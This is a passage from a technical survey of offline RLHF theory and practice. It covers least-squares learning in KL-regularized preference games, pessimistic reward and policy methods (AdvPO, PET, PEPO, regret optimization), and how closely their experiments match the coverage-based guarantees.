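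This condition is weaker than unilateral coverage, which Cui and Du call the minimal requirement. Their claim is about conditions that restrict only which pairs the data contain, whereas $G_C$ also depends on the true preferences, so a developer cannot check from the dataset whether $G_C$ is small. In World 2 of the four-response example, D always beats A but no covered response beats A, so $G_C$ is 1 at any $C$ for a policy that always gives A.

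The method replaces the search over preference functions with ordinary regression, but the theorem uses many rounds, each of which fits a new policy. With 100,000 comparisons, 100,000 unlabelled pairs, and implied rewards that differ by at most 2, it uses 20,000 rounds. The policy class must also contain the exact solution to every round's problem.

### Plain least squares in KL-regularized games

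Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, drop pessimism altogether. Their algorithm fits the payoff by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game with KL costs. The payoff runs from −1 to 1, like $\ell^*$. Under unilateral coverage, the duality gap, now including the KL costs, is at most of order

$$\left(\frac1\beta+\frac1{\beta^3}\right)\frac{C_{\text{uni}}\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

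Here $C_{\text{uni}}$ averages a version of the earlier measure $D^2$ over pairs of responses, so it accounts for generalization. The rate is $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for the pessimistic method of Ye and colleagues.

The argument is short for a single prompt with symmetric preferences. Each equilibrium policy is the best KL-regularized reply to itself. By the closed form from the first section,

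$$\hat\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\sum_b\hat\ell(a,b)\hat\pi(b)\Big),$$

and the same holds for $\pi^*$ with $\ell^*$. Write $v=\hat\pi-\pi^*$ and $e=\hat\ell-\ell^*$. Taking logarithms, subtracting one equation from the other and summing with weights $v(a)$ gives

$$\beta\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\Big]=\sum_{a,b}v(a)\,e(a,b)\,\pi^*(b)+\sum_{a,b}v(a)\,\hat\ell(a,b)\,v(b).$$

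The last sum is zero because $\hat\ell(a,b)=-\hat\ell(b,a)$, so each term cancels with its mirror image. Only errors against the true equilibrium policy remain. Errors on pairs where $\hat\pi$ wrongly favours both responses make no difference, even though the data may hardly cover those pairs. A plug-in method with a reward has no such cancellation, so the error under the learned policy stays in its bound.

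The left side is at least $\beta\|v\|_1^2$, where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. So the distance between the two policies is at most $1/\beta$ times the largest average error against $\pi^*$.

The KL penalty also makes the best reply change smoothly with the opponent's policy. A small shift in that policy changes the exponent of the best reply by at most the size of the shift divided by $\beta$, and a slightly wrong reply loses only $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the best reply. The loss therefore grows with the square of the payoff error, and for least squares the squared error shrinks as $1/n$.

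These steps also explain the factor $1/\beta^3$. The squared distance between the policies contributes $1/\beta^2$, and the loss from imperfect replies contributes the remaining $1/\beta$. The whole factor is 2 at $\beta=1$, about 1,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and about a million at $\beta=0.01$. The corresponding factor for plug-in learning with a reward was exponential in $1/\beta$. However, that result derived coverage from the KL penalty, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume coverage separately.

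As with true reward, the fast rate does not hold for the plain win rate. For a challenger with KL divergence $K$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the bound is the sum of an added loss of $\beta K$ and a term proportional to $1/(\beta^3n)$. Choosing $\beta$ to balance the two gives a bound that shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons.

Computing the equilibrium exactly would be impractical for a language model, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play, in which both players repeatedly update their policies using the fitted payoff. After $T$ updates, this adds an error of at most about $24/(\beta\sqrt T)$. Guaranteeing an added error of at most 0.1 takes about 58,000 updates at $\beta=1$ and 5.8 million at $\beta=0.1$.

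Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the first offline guarantee without pessimism for KL-regularized games. Wu and colleagues had earlier analysed greedy learning for general preferences with the same kind of KL-regularized objective. In their simulation, greedy learning also nearly matched optimistic learning for general preferences. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) studies games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

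These results are consistent with the case for pessimism with rewards, where pessimism is valuable because it removes the need to cover policies other than the comparator. In a game, learning an unbeaten policy requires data on every challenger anyway, and plug-in methods for rewards also work when the data cover every policy. The difference in rates doesn't show that pessimism slows learning, since pessimistic methods for rewards also reached a $1/n$ rate once the proof used the curvature of the KL penalty.

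Without enough coverage, least squares fails in games too. Suppose a safe response has reference probability 1/2 and always beats every other response, including a bad one with reference probability 1/10,000. With 1,000 comparisons, there is an 82% chance that the bad response never appears, and the fitted function may then assign it probability 1 of beating the safe one. At $\beta=0.05$, the equilibrium of the fitted game gives the bad response more than 99.9% of the time. If the opponent could use only well-covered responses, the learner would have no reason to abandon the safe one.

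## How closely training methods follow the theory

Language model training differs from the idealized learning in the theorems in five main ways. Some of these differences remove the theoretical guarantee, and others only weaken it.

| The theorems assume | Training usually involves | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Responses from many other models | Voids it for methods that penalize distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, unless the data also cover $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
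| A valid confidence width | A heuristic width | Voids it if the width is too small, weakens it if too large |
| Exact optimization | A limited number of gradient steps | Weakens it, but can void it if the search for the worst reward stops early |
| $\beta$ set from the comparator's coverage | $\beta$ tuned on a judge's score | Changes little if the judge is accurate, otherwise weakens it |
| A small finite class | A network with billions of weights | Weakens it until the bound exceeds any possible loss |

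### What each gap does

For each UltraFeedback prompt, GPT-4 scored four responses from various models, and the highest-scoring response was paired as the preferred one with one of the others. χPO penalizes a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely gives, however often it appears in such data. Barla and colleagues simulated this with three responses. The best one made up 93% of the data, but $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gave it only 0.025% of the time. A policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of 1.1 relative to the data and 4,000 relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. χPO chose a worse response. A weaker guarantee holds if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives no response more than $B$ times as often as the data do. The learner then needs at most $B^2$ times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the simulation, that factor is about 1,100. Methods that search over plausible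 rewards avoid the problem because they measure error on the pairs that annotators compared.

For neural networks, developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores vary. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that with five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. The formula behind that figure implies that reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 models. The variance also doesn't reveal a mistake that all the models have learned, because they agree with each other.

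Hahami and colleagues let an adversary lower the reward distribution, subject to KL regularization of strength $\beta$. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, this subtracts a penalty of $s^2/(2\beta)$ from the mean, which is $s/(2\beta)$ standard deviations. With $s=\beta=0.05$, the penalty is only half a standard deviation, so the true reward lies below the penalized one 31% of the time. The rule can still be sensible, but it is not a lower confidence bound. They also suggest that freely tuning the penalty may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty, and that fixing it at the theoretical value removes this compensation.

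Inexact policy optimization is less serious when the learner has a valid lower confidence bound. If PPO stops with a pessimistic value 0.05 below the maximum, the middle term in the usual three-term argument is at most 0.05 instead of at most zero, so the bound on the loss grows by 0.05. The error in the learned policy's estimated value still drops out of the bound. Stopping an adversary early is more dangerous, because the learner may still overestimate its own policy if the adversary has not found the worst plausible reward. Validation loss is not a reliable signal for when to stop, since Barla and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the best win rate.

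Not knowing the comparator's coverage loosens the bound, as it does for χPO, but tuning $\beta$ can recover much of the difference. Suppose a developer tries ten values and a judge compares each resulting policy with a fixed opponent on 805 prompts, the number in AlpacaEval 2.0. By Hoeffding's inequality, all ten measured win rates are within about 6 points of the judge's long-run rates with 95% probability, so the policy with the highest measured win rate is at most about 12 points worse than the best of the ten. But the judge's comparisons are new labels, so the procedure is no longer strictly offline, and it selects for the judge's preferences.

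A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights belongs to a finite class, but the logarithm of the number of possible networks is about 78 billion, while UltraFeedback has about 61,000 comparisons. A bound proportional to $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ is then far larger than any possible loss. Freezing the network and fitting only its last layer would make the bound much smaller. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.2 before other factors. However, reward-model training usually adjusts the features on the same comparisons, so the bound for fixed features does not strictly apply.

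### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, adapt the linear theory to a trained reward model. Let $e(x,a)$ be the vector that enters the model's last layer. The width is

$$\Gamma(x,a)=b\sqrt{e(x,a)^\top M^{-1}e(x,a)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{data}}e(x,a)\,e(x,a)^\top,$$

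where the sum runs over both responses in every comparison. A developer can compute $M^{-1}$ once, so the width costs little during training and needs no ensemble.

AdvPO finds the reward model's last-layer weights that, within an ellipsoid, are worst for the policy as a whole, as in the linear theory. It subtracts the value of a baseline response for each prompt, such as the one annotators preferred. The minimum has a closed form, so ordinary gradient ascent can optimize the resulting objective.

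The theorem behind the confidence width assumes an infinitely wide network, and its error bound includes a constant that AdvPO ignores. The data and the confidence level should determine the radius $b$, but Zhang and colleagues choose $b^2$ from 1, 5, 10 and 15. They look for a value that keeps uncertainty stable late in training and gives a high reward on validation prompts.

The matrix $M$ also sums over individual responses, whereas Zhu and colleagues built theirs from differences between compared responses, since comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Summing over individual responses treats a feature as well measured even if both responses in every pair share it. In their four-response example, the weight on the first feature depends on a single unlucky label, and the correct width for the two bad responses is 3.00. At the same radius, $M$, scaled by the number of comparisons,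 gives a width of about 0.03. The learner would then choose the same bad response as a plug-in method. A much larger radius would prevent this, but the tuning procedure does not ensure that the chosen radius is large enough.

In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, a 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers reversed 30% of them at random. The estimated uncertainty rose with the gap between the learned reward and the 13-billion-parameter model's reward. Uncertainty estimated from three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise consistently with this gap on the summarization task. Without a KL penalty, PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the 13-billion-parameter model's reward high.

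A further test used reward models trained on human labels, with 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people voted whenever its judgments were inconsistent or it declared a tie. The table gives AdvPO's results, with ties omitted.

| Opponent | Assistant: wins | Assistant: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
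| PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| PPO with baseline responses | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 39.0% |
| Separate penalty on each response | 36.0% | 24.5% | 67.0% | 30.0% |
| AdvPO without baseline responses | 36.5% | 30.5% | 74.0% | 17.0% |

Much of AdvPO's advantage over PPO on summaries seems to come from the baseline responses. Subtracting a constant for each prompt leaves PPO's ideal solution unchanged, but it may make training less noisy. Comparing AdvPO with a version of PPO that also uses baselines best isolates the effect of pessimism. AdvPO wins more often on both tasks in this comparison, but with so few prompts, neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

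### A pessimistic reward model

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* puts the pessimism into the reward model before policy training begins. Its method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. Draw 64 responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest learned reward.
2. Lower that response's reward relative to the reward of a response from the reference policy.
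3. Keep the reward model's predictions close to the labels in the comparison data.

Best-of-64 sampling replaces the policy in the adversarial game. For a given reward, it picks the highest-scoring of 64 responses, so the researchers do not need to train a policy against every version of the reward model.

Under the theorem, best-of-$N$ sampling with the pessimistic reward competes with any best-of-$N$ policy that the data cover. The bound has no KL term and has the form $(C^2+1)/\sqrt n$, where $C$ is Zhan and colleagues' coefficient. The proof assumes that the learned reward is the worst one for the learned policy, but PET searches for the reward under which the best available policy scores lowest. The two rewards can differ unless the maximum and minimum can be swapped. Huang and colleagues found the same difficulty in the imitation-loss method.

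At $N=64$ the theorem also adds little. Best-of-64 sampling makes no response more than 64 times as likely as it was under the sampling model. If the comparisons came from that model, they would cover every policy in the class, and a plug-in method, which uses no pessimism, would also have a guarantee. Pessimism matters more when PPO can move the policy further from the sampling model, but the theorem does not cover PPO.

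The evidence for dropping the KL penalty comes from an experiment in which 1-billion-parameter Pythia models summarized Reddit posts and Qwen2.5-32B compared their summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

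Pessimistic training prevented the collapse that occurred when PPO optimized the ordinary reward without a penalty, but it did not clearly improve on PPO with the ordinary reward and a penalty. Averaged over two random seeds, the win rates were 41.4% for the pessimistic reward without a penalty and 40.5% for the ordinary reward with a penalty. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the pessimistic policy to the ordinary, penalized policy 57% of the time, but to the DPO policy only 51% of the time.

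On a task of writing positive film reviews, the same model produced the training labels and scored the results, so its score was the true objective. Averaged over two seeds, PET with PPO scored 96.1% and DPO scored 95.0%, but PET's two results were about 4 points apart. PET improved best-of-$N$ summaries by 3 to 10 points, depending on $N$.

### Agreement between policies

PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, does not need to know which policy generated the data. It splits the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. Leaving out a normalizing factor for each member of the ensemble, the combined policy is

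$$\hat\pi(a\mid x)\propto\min_{\ell\le L}\pi_\ell(a\mid x).$$

Suppose one policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they make the combined policy give the first response 71% of the time. If a single label favors a rare response by chance, only the policy whose subset contains that label can give the response too much probability as a result.

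Rejection sampling can draw from the combined policy without computing its normalizing constant. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum of the policies' probabilities for that response, divided by the probability under the policy it was drawn from. In the example, it accepts 70% of draws.

For finite sets of prompts and responses, the theorem bounds the loss in regularized value using only the comparator's coverage by the actual data. With $S$ prompts, $A$ responses and rewards between 0 and $R$, the loss is at most of order

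$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}e^{R}SA^2}{n}},\;\frac{C^{\pi^*}_\infty e^{R}SA^2}{\beta n}\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors, with both coefficients relative to the data source. The learner does not have to know either coefficient. However, the factor $A^2$ makes the bound useless for text.

There also have to be enough policies that, for each pair, at least one is pessimistic. With $L$ policies, the proof bounds the chance of failure on a given pair by $e^{-2L/7}$. For one prompt, three responses and 95% confidence, it requires 19 policies. Barla and colleagues train between two and four, and with three the bound for a single pair is 42%. They also use a constant margin instead of one that depends on the number of comparisons, though varying the constant made little difference.

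DPO's loss does not constrain responses that appear in no subset, so all the policies can raise the probability of the same unseen response. Taking the minimum then offers no protection, and the proof's argument for pessimism does not resolve this case.

The language-model experiments used UltraFeedback, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Each policy in the ensemble was a small set of added weights on one shared, frozen network, so the ensemble needed little extra memory. The table gives win rates against the initial model at each method's best epoch.

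| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, but they measure only variation between prompts, because all runs used one random seed. Over several epochs, DPO's win rate rose and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when the ensemble was large enough. Part of that stability may come from shorter training, since each policy is trained on only $1/L$ of the data and takes fewer gradient steps per epoch. Barla and colleagues also report good results with the Yi-34B model.

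These results come from an approximation that takes the minimum separately for each token. Exact sampling became impractical because the policies diverged as training continued, and the sampler rejected nearly every response. With exact sampling, evaluation on 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level approximation. The approximation is more pessimistic, so the theorem still requires only single-policy coverage, but the estimation error can be larger.

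### Regret instead of worst-case value

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that maximizing worst-case value is too cautious. They minimize the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same plausible reward. An adversary may change the learned rewards for a prompt by a total of $\omega$. Its best move is to raise the reward of one response, which gives a worst-case regret of

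$$\omega+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\omega\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

When three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and $\omega=0.5$, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%. Maximizing worst-case value would split the probability equally between the first two. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks every response correctly, minimizing worst-case regret earns at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case value.

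That condition excludes the ranking errors that pessimism is meant to handle. If the ranking were correct, a plug-in learner would already choose the best response. The adversary's budget also does not depend on how often each response appears in the data, so neither objective favours responses with more evidence. In Huang and colleagues' four-response example with the wrong reward, the regret method gives the bad response at least as often as the safe one, whatever the budget. Maximizing worst-case value with this budget has the same flaw, so its poor results do not show that the data-dependent methods in earlier sections are too cautious.

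Wang and colleagues also analyse a set of plausible rewards that does depend on coverage. The bound for the regret method then involves differences between the best policy's density ratios and those of every policy that is optimal under some plausible reward. These differences can be small if the policies are similar. But if the best policy's largest density ratio is 2 and one of the other policies always gives a response with reference probability 1/200, the coefficient is 200. Unlike the guarantee for maximizing worst-case value, this one therefore depends on the coverage of policies other than the comparator.

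The training method modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each relative to the others. The modification adds a bonus to responses that have a high learned reward but a low probability under the current policy. This encourages variety among high-scoring responses, whereas a lower confidence bound would penalize a rare response if the data contained little information about it. The budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model.

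The experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and measured quality with a larger reward model. The table gives the highest average score each method reached during training, relative to the initial model and averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Regret, with a smoothed bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the bonus on one response | 1.17 |
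| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The simpler regret method did no better than GRPO, so the gain depended on the smoothing and the growing budget. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the method, which requires information an offline learner does not have. Comparing the highest scores also gives every method perfect early stopping, which hides the main expected benefit of pessimism, that quality should not collapse when training continues.

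### What the experiments measured

The four studies differ widely in scale and in how they judged quality.

| Method | Largest policy | Judge of quality | Evidence on uncertainty or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | 7 billion parameters | A larger reward model; GPT-4, with people settling unclear cases | Correlation between uncertainty and reward error; KL divergence |
| PET | 1 billion | Qwen2.5-32B; the labelling model for film reviews | KL divergence |
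| PEPO | 34 billion | Llama-3-70B | Agreement between policies |
| Regret optimization | 0.5 billion | A larger reward model | KL divergence; agreement between reward models |

None of these quantities is a coverage coefficient. KL divergence can be small when coverage is poor, and a reward model that generalizes well may be accurate even when the divergence is large. PET's policy with a divergence of 114 and a competitive win rate may be an example of the second case.

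The correlation that Zhang and colleagues found is the most direct evidence that a practical uncertainty estimate is informative, but it does not show that the confidence intervals contain the true reward. Halving the width of every interval would leave the correlation unchanged but could make most of the intervals wrong. Because their setup treats the larger reward model's scores as the true rewards, researchers could test the intervals directly by counting how often that model's reward gap between a response and the baseline falls inside the estimated interval.

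The count would have to use responses from the trained policy. In the earlier example of 1,000 worthless responses, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the highest estimate averaged 1.62. Subtracting 0.82 from each estimate gives a lower bound that is valid for 95% of the responses. But the response with the highest estimate would still have a lower bound of 0.80 on average, although its true reward is 0.
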